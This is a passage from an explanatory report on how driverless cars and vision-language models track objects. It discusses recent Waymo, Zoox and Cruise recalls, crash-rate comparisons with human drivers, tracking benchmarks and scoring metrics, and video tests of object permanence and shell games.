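Zoox also recalled software in March 2025 because it "may have incorrectly anticipated a collision," as quoted by NHTSA, and braked too hard. NHTSA's investigation found that Zoox vehicles contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. Either a ghost track or a bad forecast for a real object can cause hard braking of this kind, and the quoted wording is consistent with both.

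### Failures of recognition and decision

Most of the large recalls since late 2025 don't concern tracking. In the school-bus recall of December 2025, Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for buses with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, but sometimes started moving again too early. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software also had a rule against obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and afterward the software sometimes determined that a stopped Waymo car was blocking the bus and should move. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The cars had evidently detected the buses, so the fault was in how the software ranked the rule to stop against the rule not to obstruct, although a change to prediction had triggered it.

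Waymo finished installing its remedy in November 2025, but its cars continued to pass stopped school buses. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after the remedy. The Austin, Texas, school district documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026).

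At least one of the later incidents involved a human mistake. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff a prompt asking whether it was a school bus with active signals. A remote worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped. To a bystander, the Waymo car's error would have looked the same as the fault in the recall, so a car's actions alone are not a reliable guide to the cause.

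Waymo's recall over flooded roads also concerns a driving decision. On 20 April 2026, an empty car reached an impassable stretch of floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected the water and drove on at reduced speed. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive when flood risk was high.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes, one of recognition and one of decision: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it put too much priority on avoiding other hazards.

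Waymo updated the software in June, but the problem returned, with eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo released another update on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, and that three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company halted freeway trips nationwide. It filed a second recall on 19 November and was still working on a permanent remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

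A system can track every cone accurately and still fail to recognize that a row of them marks a closed lane. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) also mentions an earlier Waymo recall over how its cars responded to poles and similar permanent objects. Tracking was probably not the problem there either, because these objects don't move.

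Zoox recalled its driverless cars in 2026 because their software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene behind heavy smoke, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. Because smoke hides objects, this could be mistaken for a tracking failure, but nothing in the filing suggests that the car had been tracking firefighters and then lost them. The regulator's main concern was access for emergency crews. A week before the recall, the top US vehicle safety official had described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

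NHTSA has also investigated Tesla's camera-based driving system, which requires a human driver to supervise it. It opened one investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. Poor visibility affects detection first, and the system cannot track a person it never detected. NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025 into cars that ran red lights or drove into opposing lanes. That behaviour suggests the system failed to recognise signals and markings, or made a bad decision about them.

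| Recall | Vehicles | Collisions described | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, articulated bus, 2023 | 300 | 1 | Outdated motion of a hidden part |
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2024 | 444 | 2 | Misjudged motion |
| Zoox, car leaving a driveway, 2025 | 270 | 1 | Overconfident prediction |
| Zoox, person lying beside the car, 2025 | 270 | 1, before the fault occurred | Lost track |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | 3,067 | 0 | Decision rule |
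| Waymo, flooded roads, 2026 | 3,791 | 0 | Decision rule |
| Waymo, construction zones, 2026 | 3,871 | 0 | Unrecognised scene or decision rule |
| Zoox, smoke, 2026 | 105 | 0 | Unrecognised scene |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, 2026 | 4,488 | 0 | Unrecognised scene or decision rule |
| Waymo, police hand signals, 2026 | 4,488 | 1 | Lost track or forgotten instruction |

The vehicle counts reflect fleet size because they include every car running the affected software, whether or not the defect ever showed in that car. All the collisions in the table involved faults of movement or memory, but this may partly reflect how faults come to be reported. A collision often prompts a filing, and anyone can photograph a robotaxi passing a school bus, but a lost track goes unnoticed unless it leads to a visible incident.

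### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Rivers reports that Waymo's latest figure, from September 2026, is 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the company's earlier figures of 80% fewer crashes causing injury, 91% fewer causing serious injury and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. Waymo's cars passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and have since passed 200 million.

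Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of robotaxi driving, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. For the robotaxis, they counted all crashes of a given severity, regardless of fault, and divided them by the miles driven with nobody at the wheel. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes, adjusted the rate to match the areas where the robotaxis drove most, and allowed for minor injuries that people never report to the police.

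This comparison could exaggerate Waymo's advantage for several reasons. Waymo employees carried it out, and they raised the human crash rate using an estimate of unreported injuries. This adjustment matters less for serious crashes, which are much harder to leave unreported. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and old cars without automatic emergency braking, so the advantage over a sober driver in a new car would probably be smaller. Waymo also chooses where and when its cars drive. After it withdrew them from freeways in November 2026, they could no longer crash there, while human drivers continued to use those roads in all conditions.

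These objections could reduce the fleet's advantage, but only a very large error in the comparison would eliminate it. If human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the same distance, a 95% reduction means the fleet had five. Even if the fair human figure were only 50, the fleet would still have had 90% fewer. A fleet that often lost track of people in its path, without any backup to catch the error, would also be unlikely to achieve such a low rate for pedestrians.

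### Why these records give no rate of tracking failures

The rate of crashes due to tracking depends on two unknown quantities. If *F* is the number of tracking failures per mile and *p* is the chance that one of them leads to a crash, that rate is

*C* = *F* × *p*

Fleets can have the same crash rate even if their cars lose track of important objects at very different rates. For example, tracking errors would cause one crash every 10 million miles if cars lost track of an important object every 1,000 miles and one loss in 10,000 led to a crash. The rate would be the same if they lost track every million miles and one loss in 10 led to a crash. NHTSA put Waymo's total at approximately two million miles a week in late 2025. A fleet driving that much would have 2,000 such losses a week in the first case and two in the second.

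Those two fleets would need different fixes. The first has a poor tracker but strong backups, so a small change to its planner or braking could make many hidden tracking errors dangerous. The second has a good tracker, and most of its remaining risk comes from what the car does after a rare failure.

Crash reports don't separate the two either. A federal order requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, but not a track that disappears and returns without a collision. Some collisions are also exempt, including, according to NHTSA, one of the four in the Zoox braking investigation. A crash report also can't include the cause unless the company examines its logs and discloses what it found.

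Recall filings sometimes name a cause, but not consistently. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the version of the bus filing on NHTSA's standard form, lists the cause of the defect as "NR", for "not reported". Waymo's form for the towed pickup has the same entry. The defect description can also be very brief. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) describes the defect in one sentence, as cars unnecessarily crossing lane lines at or near intersections, a behavior that almost any part of the system could cause.

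A keyword search of the filings wouldn't reliably identify tracking failures. Cruise called the bus fault a prediction issue, although it began with outdated information about a hidden object. The word "tracking" appears in Waymo's filing on the pickup, but it means that the pickup wasn't following in line behind the tow truck.

Companies also have some discretion over which faults become recalls. Waymo discussed the pickup collisions with NHTSA on five dates before filing in February 2024, when all its cars already had the new software. It described the risk as low and the situation as exceptionally rare, but said the collisions were unusual enough to warrant a report. If engineers find a similar fault in their logs before anyone is hit, and judge that it isn't a safety defect, they can fix it in the next release without a public filing.

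## Tests on recorded driving data

Public benchmarks built from recorded drives reveal tracking errors that fleet records leave out, including those that would never cause a crash.

### How a benchmark is built

Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) made the *nuScenes* dataset by driving two cars, each with six cameras, five radars and a lidar, around Boston and Singapore. They picked 1,000 short scenes by hand from 15 hours of driving, favouring busy junctions, jaywalkers, rare vehicles and other difficult situations. Annotators then drew a three-dimensional box around each object and recorded its class. Labelled frames contain an average of 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians.

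Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) also chose crowded and unusual scenes for *Argoverse 2*, but from six American cities. They note that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as common in Miami as in Detroit, so software trained in one city may do badly in another. Each object in the dataset keeps one identifier for the whole scene, which allows a benchmark to score tracking as well as detection.

| Dataset | Scenes | Length of each | Labels per second | Object classes | Cities |
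|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 1,000 | 20 s | 2 | 23 | 2 |
| Argoverse 2 | 1,000 | 15 s | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| Waymo Open Dataset | 1,150 | About 20 s | 10 | 4 | 3 |

These datasets cover far less driving than a fleet does. The nuScenes scenes last about 5.5 hours in total, or roughly 90 kilometres (55 miles) at the cars' average speed of 16 km/h. A failure that happens once every 1,000 miles would probably not appear in them. The researchers also chose the scenes for difficulty, so the error rates can't be converted into failures per mile of ordinary driving.

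A tracker's score also depends on which objects are labelled. The nuScenes annotators labelled an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it, and Argoverse 2 labels only objects within five metres of the drivable area. The woman who walks behind a parked van may therefore have no label while she is hidden. In frames where she has no label, a tracker isn't penalised for dropping her, and can be charged with a false detection if it correctly reports her position. With only two labels a second, a track can also break and recover between labels without affecting the score.

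### MOTA, IDF1 and HOTA

To score a tracker, evaluators first pair its boxes with the labelled boxes in each frame. A pair that is close enough is a true positive (TP). An unmatched labelled box is a false negative (FN), or miss, and an unmatched tracker box is a false positive (FP), or phantom. *HOTA* (Luiten, Ošep and colleagues, 2020) describes the three main ways to turn these counts into a score.

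Multi-object tracking accuracy, or MOTA, adds up the errors and divides by *N*, the number of labelled boxes:

MOTA = 1 − (FN + FP + IDSW) / *N*

IDSW is the number of identity switches. Each switch counts once, in the frame where the identity changes, however long the wrong identity lasts.

IDF1 instead pairs whole tracks with whole objects. Each object can have only one track, and the scoring software chooses the pairing that gives the highest result:

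IDF1 = IDTP / (IDTP + ½ IDFN + ½ IDFP)

IDTP is the number of boxes that match between paired tracks and objects. IDFN is the number of unmatched labelled boxes, and IDFP is the number of unmatched reported boxes.

Luiten and colleagues designed higher order tracking accuracy, or HOTA, to balance detection against identity:

HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

DetA = TP / (TP + FN + FP)

AssA = the average, over all true positives, of TPA / (TPA + FNA + FPA)

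For each true positive, TPA is the number of true positives with the same object and the same track, including itself. FNA counts the object's remaining labelled boxes, which the tracker either missed or assigned to a different track. FPA counts the track's remaining boxes, which matched a different object or none. The published score averages the result over 19 thresholds for how much the boxes must overlap.

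Suppose a tracker detects one object perfectly in all 100 frames but changes its identity halfway. The identity change is the only error in 100 boxes, so MOTA is 0.99. IDF1 can match only one of the two tracks to the object. This leaves 50 labelled boxes and 50 reported boxes unmatched, each counted at half weight, so IDF1 is 50 / (50 + 25 + 25) = 0.50. HOTA is √(1 × 0.5), or about 0.71, because detection is perfect but each box shares a track with only half of the object's boxes.

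The scores rank this error differently against a gap in detection:

| What the tracker does over 100 frames | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the object throughout but changes its identity halfway | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Keeps its identity but misses 20 frames in a row | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Keeps its identity but misses every fifth frame | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The last two rows are identical, although at ten frames a second one tracker reports nothing for two seconds and the other has only brief gaps. All three formulas count misses regardless of when they happen, so they can't measure the clustering that, as the braking calculations showed, makes a reset likely.

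Caesar and colleagues added a separate measure for this, the longest gap in each object's track, because they considered many short breaks more acceptable than missing an object for several seconds. A detector can do well on this measure and poorly on the main score. With the same tracking method, the main score was 17.9% using a lidar detector called Megvii and 4.5% using a camera detector called MonoDIS. Yet of the detectors they compared, MonoDIS did best on the longest-gap measure, though it also had the most broken tracks.

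That main score is a version of MOTA. A low confidence threshold finds more objects but lets in more phantoms, so the nuScenes score averages MOTA over 40 thresholds, each identified by its recall *r*, the share of real objects the tracker finds:

sMOTA = max(0, 1 − (IDSW + FP + FN − (1 − *r*)*N*) / *rN*)

The term (1 − *r*)*N* removes the misses that are unavoidable at a given recall. The average is usually called AMOTA. Without the floor at zero, AMOTA can be far below zero. *NOVA* reports values near −130% and −142%, caused mainly by noisy detections, for unfamiliar object categories on another dataset.

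Luiten and colleagues suggest that a driver-assistance system needs to detect every pedestrian and avoid false detections, and that linking detections correctly over time may matter less. That is reasonable for an emergency brake, which reacts to whatever is directly ahead. It fits the Tempe crash poorly, because the car needed a few seconds of unbroken tracking history to predict that the pedestrian would cross. Luiten and colleagues also say that short-term prediction requires recent paths that don't mix two objects, but not long, unbroken tracks. An average over a whole scene doesn't show whether a track broke while a pedestrian was standing still or just as she stepped into the road.

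### Similar scores, different failures

In *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026) tested how much a single score can hide. They gave seven trackers identical detections from recordings that a robot made among pedestrians on a university campus, then looked for moments when the detector lost someone it had been detecting for at least half a second. A tracker passed if, throughout the gap, it kept reporting that person with the right identity and a reasonably placed box. A separate test checked whether the tracker gave the person the same identity afterwards.

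The seven trackers' HOTA scores ran only from 24.3% to 29.7%, but their behaviour in gaps differed enormously. Four of them show the range:

| Tracker | HOTA | Correct throughout a 1-second gap | Same identity after a 1.5-second gap | Typical frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PedRefTrack | 29.7% | 37.0% | 69.8% | 75 |
| Fast-Poly | 27.5% | Under 1% | 55.8% | 29 |
| SimpleTrack | 26.5% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 2 |
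| CBMOT | 26.5% | Under 1% | 41.9% | 315 |

SimpleTrack, the tracker by Pang and colleagues, has the same HOTA score as CBMOT. It kept reporting the person correctly in nearly half of the one-second gaps, while CBMOT almost never did. But on the small computer the researchers used, SimpleTrack processed only about two frames a second, a fifth of what a typical lidar produces. A robot designer would have good reason to reject CBMOT for losing people during gaps and SimpleTrack for being too slow, but couldn't learn of either problem from their HOTA scores.

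Fast-Poly often restored a person's identity after a gap without having reported a usable position during it. It also started tracks sooner than PedRefTrack, the researchers' own design, which waits for more evidence. After 0.2 seconds, Fast-Poly had stable tracks for 45% of the people who appeared, compared with 29% for PedRefTrack. People walking close together caused fewer failures than one-second gaps did, and the failures from closeness rose mainly when people were less than half a metre apart.

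When the researchers gave PedRefTrack the true identities and movements, it followed hidden people far better, passing 87% of the one-second gaps, but its HOTA rose by less than four points, to 33.3%. The researchers had tuned the trackers for HOTA, extending each adjustable coasting limit only until the score began to fall. This tuning may explain part of the trackers' poor performance in gaps.

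These results come from tests of one detector on people moving at walking pace, so the percentages won't transfer to cars. The researchers found an error in the benchmark's official scoring code. It had overstated how much boxes overlapped in height, which inflated everyone's results, so their corrected scores aren't comparable with the public rankings.

Scores also depend heavily on conditions. *Radar-Informed 3D Multi-Object Tracking under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reports that CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, has an average precision of 58% on nuScenes but only 33% on TruckScenes, a dataset with more rain, fog, snow and darkness. Average precision combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are real. TruckScenes also uses a different set of sensors, so weather and light may not explain the whole drop.

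### What counts as a correct detection

All these scores depend on how closely a predicted box must match the labelled one to count as correct. Waymo's benchmark requires a vehicle's box to overlap the labelled one by at least 70%, measured as the volume they share divided by the volume they cover together. nuScenes and Argoverse 2 accept any box whose centre is within 2 metres of the labelled box's centre. The overlap rule rejects many useful detections, because a car behind another vehicle may detect only that vehicle's rear and have to estimate its length. The centre rule ignores which way the box faces.

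Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Errors*, propose comparing only the parts of the boxes nearest the car. For a predicted box *P* and a labelled box *G*, they take the six corners of each that are closest to the car, *P*′ and *G*′, and measure how far each corner is from the surface of the other box. The contour error is the largest of these distances:

*E* = max( max *d*(*p*, *G*), max *d*(*g*, *P*) ), for *p* in *P*′ and *g* in *G*′

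A detection counts if *E* is at most 0.5 metres for a pedestrian, 2.5 metres for a car or 4 metres for a truck. On nuScenes, the 70% overlap rule rejected 47% of the car matches and 75% of the pedestrian matches that the *E* rule accepted. Fewer than 0.1% of car and pedestrian matches passed the overlap rule but failed the *E* rule.

To isolate the effect of the rule, Kaul and colleagues scored the same output from one lidar tracker, AB3DMOT, under several rules. For cars, AMOTA ranged from 0.454 to 0.505 and an averaged version of HOTA from 0.618 to 0.664. Centre distance gave the highest scores, followed closely by contour error. The researchers point out that a higher score may only mean that the rule is looser, and they chose their own distance limits partly to maximise the score.

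There is little evidence that contour error responds to wrong headings. Among 1,474 cars within 30 metres whose predicted heading was wrong by more than 30 degrees, contour error accepted 1,463 and centre distance accepted 1,467. A box turned by 180 degrees occupies the same space, so its contour error is zero. Reversed boxes probably account for many of these cases, since an overlap rule set at 50% accepted 1,424 of the 1,474 cars. A reversed heading can be a serious error for a planner because it may imply that an approaching car is driving away.

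### Measuring errors by the braking they cause

A missed car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers the usual scores as much as a missed car 10 metres straight ahead. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* replaces this equal weighting with an estimate of how hard the autonomous car would have to brake.

For phantoms, the measure is false speed reduction (FSR). If the car is travelling at speed *v* and a phantom at distance *R* appears to be moving at speed *u*, the deceleration needed to avoid hitting it is

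*a* = (*v* − *u*)² / 2(*R* − (*v* − *u*)*t*)

where *t* is a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. FSR is the time the phantom lasts, *T*, multiplied by the average deceleration it calls for, *ā*:

FSR = *T* × *ā*

A car at 10 metres per second that detects a stationary phantom 28 metres ahead would need to brake at 100 / (2 × 25) = 2 metres per second squared. If the required braking stays at about that level for 1.5 seconds, FSR is 3 metres per second, just above the study's threshold of 2.5 for a critical error.

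Maximum deceleration rate (MDR) is the hardest braking the car would need to avoid a missed object, across all the frames in which the system misses it. The calculation allows for the object's own acceleration and caps the result at 10 metres per second squared, roughly the limit of tyre grip. A value of 4 or more counts as critical. A third measure calculates the steering needed in the same way. In one scene, the system missed a vehicle directly ahead for 38 frames. Braking alone would have required the maximum deceleration, but a gentle lane change would have been enough if the next lane was free.

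The study compared three systems. AB3DMOT and CenterPoint use lidar, and BEVFusion combines lidar with cameras. These are the results for cars:

| | AB3DMOT | CenterPoint | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **nuScenes** | | | |
| Phantom tracks | 36,239 | 40,172 | 3,440 |
| Total FSR (m/s) | 60,242 | 39,955 | 4,723 |
| Missed cars | 3,252 | 3,554 | 3,865 |
| Total MDR (m/s²) | 7,550 | 8,247 | 9,766 |
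| **Argoverse 2** | | | |
| Phantom tracks | 56,614 | 108,054 | 7,490 |
| Total FSR (m/s) | 5,315 | 12,025 | 1,780 |
| Missed cars | 9,074 | 8,162 | 8,617 |
| Total MDR (m/s²) | 21,214 | 16,419 | 19,261 |

On nuScenes, CenterPoint produced more phantoms than AB3DMOT but a third less needless braking, because its phantoms required less braking on average. Counting phantoms alone would have ranked AB3DMOT higher. But on Argoverse 2, CenterPoint produced more than twice as much needless braking as AB3DMOT, so the ranking doesn't hold across datasets.

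BEVFusion had by far the fewest phantoms on both datasets, but on nuScenes it missed the most cars and had the highest total MDR. This may be partly because all three systems used the same confidence threshold of 0.1, even though a confidence of 0.1 means something different in each. A lower threshold for BEVFusion would probably have detected some of the missed cars but also produced more phantoms.

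FSR is better read as a ranking than as a real loss of speed. The highest value for a single phantom was 200 metres per second (720 km/h), equivalent to maximum braking throughout a 20-second scene. The calculation averages deceleration only over the frames that require braking, then multiplies that average by the phantom's full duration. A phantom that lasts 20 seconds but requires braking at 2 metres per second squared for only one second would therefore have an FSR of 40 metres per second, although that braking would slow the car by only 2 metres per second.

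Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the study's thresholds for critical errors, and many of the rest were not dangerous either. About 90% of the missed cars rated critical on nuScenes were outside the recording car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. The method counts any object that could reach the car within five seconds under moderate acceleration, and it has no map of the lanes. It therefore includes oncoming vehicles on the far side of the road, which could in principle swerve across.

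A stricter check, which follows one predicted path for each vehicle, cut the number of critical missed cars and trucks across the three systems from 2,946 to 47, and the number of critical phantoms from 12,562 to 99. This check can overlook a collision that depends on someone changing course, so the true number of dangerous errors could be anywhere between the two counts. The study therefore recommends using its measures to find errors that deserve a closer look, not to certify that a system is safe.

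Neither FSR nor MDR measures whether a tracker keeps the same identity for an object over time. A tracker that detects a pedestrian accurately in every frame but repeatedly starts a new history for her would score a perfect zero on both, because it produces no phantoms and no misses.

### Scoring detections with a planner

Another way to weight errors is to ask whether they would change the car's plan. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network on 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes. It takes a map and the boxes of nearby objects over the past two seconds. For each quarter of a second over the next four seconds, it estimates the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square around it. They run the network once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the results:

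PKL = Σ *D*( *p*(*x* | true objects) ‖ *p*(*x* | detected objects) )

Here *x* is the car's future position, the sum runs over the future time steps, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Perfect detection gives a PKL of zero. In the worst nuScenes scene for one leading detector, a phantom detection made the truck in front appear to be reversing, so the network predicted that the car would stop when it should have continued.

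When Philion and colleagues removed objects that were close or moving fast, PKL rose but the standard nuScenes detection score hardly changed. They also chose 75 scenes in which the two measures ranked the errors differently, and asked online workers which errors looked more dangerous. The workers' choices matched PKL's ranking 79% of the time. However, some of their comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task, and the errors that look dangerous in a two-second animation may not be the ones that cause crashes.

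PKL is limited by the planner it uses. It assumes that other road users won't react to the car over those four seconds. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) adds that the planner isn't given the car's route, so it can't predict whether the car will turn at a junction. For one detector, average PKL was 0.13 when the car was stationary and 1.35 in the lowest band of moving speeds, though average precision was nearly the same. Errors may matter more as a car pulls away, or the planner's predictions may be less certain then. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) proposes an alternative measure and reports serious perception errors that PKL missed.

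PKL also can't measure identity switches directly. Its planner receives boxes drawn on an overhead map, without labels showing which object each box belongs to. If two pedestrians swap identities while their boxes stay accurate, the input and the score don't change.

### Whether a higher score means a safer car

The best evidence in favour comes from Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They tested 16 lidar detectors in the same car in the CARLA simulator, which drove 36 busy routes with each detector, and compared each detector's scores on the logged data with the number of collisions.

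Driving systems whose detectors scored higher had fewer collisions. The correlation with collisions was 0.90 for average precision and 0.91 for the nuScenes detection score, on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship. Giving more weight to nearby objects raised the correlation for average precision to 0.96. Two measures of how far detection errors shifted the planned path correlated less strongly, at 0.77 and 0.65. Neither was PKL, but the result still counts against the assumption that a planner-based score must reflect real safety better. Averaging over every frame may give too little weight to the few moments before a collision.

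These correlations are high enough to justify using detection scores for rough comparisons, especially since scoring took about four minutes and a simulated test took three days. They are weaker evidence that the scores can separate detectors of similar quality. Half of the 16 detectors were versions saved midway through training, which probably widened the range of quality, and a correlation can be strong across a wide range but weak among the best systems. The car also used only one planner, and the simulator supplied its lane and the state of traffic lights.

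The experiment used the same tracker throughout, so it supports the claim for detection scores but doesn't test it for tracking scores. Two results described earlier are less encouraging for tracking scores. A competition-winning tracker made forecasts worse than using no tracks, and the filter that Osterburg and colleagues tuned only for its score became overconfident. Salah and colleagues say that a roadside monitoring system can do well on detection benchmarks while occlusion and identity switches make its tracks too unstable to identify near misses.

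The link between errors on recorded data and driving performance is also weak for complete driving systems. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) compared driving models' errors on recorded data with their performance in simulation, and found an even weaker correlation than earlier studies had. Small errors can build up once the model controls the car. A score based on the model's own uncertainty improved the correlation by over 13%.

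A direct test of tracking scores would reverse Schreier and colleagues' design by changing only the tracker and keeping the detector and planner the same. The routes would need to include pedestrians who disappear behind parked vehicles and step out again, since ordinary traffic might contain too few of these cases to distinguish a tracker that keeps a record of hidden pedestrians from one that doesn't.

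## Tests of whether vision-language models keep track of objects in video

A car's tracker keeps an explicit record of each object, while a vision-language model has no such record unless it forms one internally. Developers now build robots on these models, so the models' ability to follow an object matters for more than question answering.

### How a model receives video

Software first samples still frames from the video, usually at equal intervals, and cuts each into small square patches. An encoder turns the patches into tokens, which are lists of numbers describing each patch's appearance and position in the video. The language part of the model then processes these tokens together with the words of the question.

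A cup sliding across a table occupies different patches in each frame. The input format doesn't link these patches, so the model has to infer that they show the same cup, even though a second, identical cup would produce very similar tokens. Many models also sample few frames or merge tokens to save computation. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue in *TOC-Bench* that this can discard the continuity a model needs to count repeated events or recognise a returning object.

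Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, give a condition for telling identical objects apart by position alone:

2*d* < Δ

Here *d* is the furthest any object moves between two frames, and Δ is the smallest distance between two objects. If the condition holds, each object is nearer to its own previous position than to any other object's. For two pedestrians a metre apart, each walking at 1.4 metres per second, meeting the condition requires about three frames a second. Chen and colleagues gave most models 32 frames from videos averaging 29 seconds, or one frame every 0.9 seconds, during which a pedestrian at that speed walks nearly 1.3 metres.

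### Quantities that survive a change of shape

Psychologists use the term "conservation" for the understanding that a quantity can stay the same when its appearance changes, as when water is poured into a taller glass. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, tested 112 models for this understanding. In 192 videos, someone spreads out a row of coins, moves a straw, pours a liquid or reshapes playdough without changing the quantity. In another 192 matched videos, the quantity does change, for example because some of the water stays in the first glass. The model chooses between "same" and two answers that name which quantity is larger. Like tracking, the test requires a model to keep a record of something as its appearance changes, though it doesn't require telling objects apart.

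Random guessing would score 33.3%, and always answering "same" would score 50%. Only 19 of the 112 models scored above 50%. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 69.1%, while six people who answered a subset of the questions averaged 98.4%. One small model came close to always answering "same", with 96% correct when the quantity stayed the same and 2% when it changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 94% correct when the quantity stayed the same and 44% when it changed.

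Luo and colleagues also counted how often a model gave correct answers for both videos in a matched pair. People managed this 96.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 41.2%. Guessing separately on each video would succeed about 11% of the time, yet 82 models scored below 10%. But the study's leading models date from 2025, and scores on another kind of test have risen steeply since then.

### Following one of several identical objects

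In a shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and shuffles them. The Perception Test, a public video benchmark, includes real recordings of such games, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on them. But Liu and Lee found that in some videos, the cups were transparent or looked different, so a model could find the ball without tracking the cups. After they removed those videos, Gemini 3 Pro scored 36% on the remaining 107. On the 65 of these with three cups and at least one swap, it scored 31%, slightly below chance.

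VET-Bench is a set of 50 synthetic cup games and 50 card games, each with three identical objects and five swaps in about 12 seconds. Every existing model tested scored near the 33% expected from guessing. With no swaps, most models were almost perfect, but a single swap sharply reduced their accuracy. The researchers describe the game as often effortless for people, but they compared the models with chance, not with a measured human score.

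Liu and Lee give a mathematical reason why the task is hard. Each swap is a permutation, or rearrangement, of the objects, and applying the permutations in sequence gives the final order. They prove that tracking five or more objects through such swaps is NC¹-complete. Transformers, the usual design for these models, are thought unable to solve such problems for arbitrarily long videos with a fixed number of layers. The limit doesn't apply if the model writes down intermediate positions. The proof doesn't explain failures with three cups and five swaps, because it doesn't apply to such small numbers.

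Training on final answers alone also failed in practice. After 60 passes through 500 videos, a small model still did no better than chance. Liu and Lee then used Molmo2, which can already output an object's coordinates every half-second. They trained it to write out those coordinates before answering, and its score on VET-Bench rose above 90%.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask About the Right Moment*, found that this version of Molmo2 fell back to 33% on the real cup games. The newer models they tested did much better on those games. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 68% on them, 94% on the synthetic cups and 96% on the cards. GPT-6.1 scored 92.5% on the real games and 100% on both the synthetic cups and the cards.

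These public videos could have been in GPT-6.1's training data, so Yang and colleagues also tested it on 56 synthetic card games that they had rendered themselves and never released. It answered correctly on all of them. When they flipped 103 of the real videos left to right, its score fell only from 92.2% to 91.3%, although memorised answers would have been wrong for many of the flipped videos. The failure that Liu and Lee reported in March 2026 was therefore not a limit of vision-language models in general. However, open models, whose weights anyone can download, still scored between 22% and 40% on the synthetic games, across eight model families.

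### Objects that disappear and return

*TOC-Bench* uses 1,951 real videos in which objects become hidden, leave the view, return or change. Its 2,323 questions cover things like how often an object disappeared and whether the one that came back was the same. To remove questions with shortcuts, Chen and colleagues discarded any that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from the text alone, a single frame or shuffled frames. The remaining questions may therefore be especially hard for models of the same family.

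GPT-5.5 did best of the 23 models tested, scoring 47.1%, compared with 89.3% for people. It was worst at counting events, scoring 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing. It scored 91% on judging whether a returning object was the same one, but this is weak evidence of tracking, because the published percentages fit a set of only 23 such questions and a model given a single frame scored 87% on them.

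| Test | People | Chance | Earlier leading model | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation of quantity | 98.4% | 33.3% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.1% | No later result |
| Synthetic cup games | Not measured | 33.3% | Gemini 3 Pro, 34% | GPT-6.1, 100% |
| Real cup games, shortcuts removed | Not measured | About 33% | Gemini 3 Pro, 36% | GPT-6.1, 92.5% |
| *TOC-Bench* | 89.3% | 30.4% | GPT-5.5, 47.1% | GPT-6.1, 52.5% (on 1,845 of the questions) |

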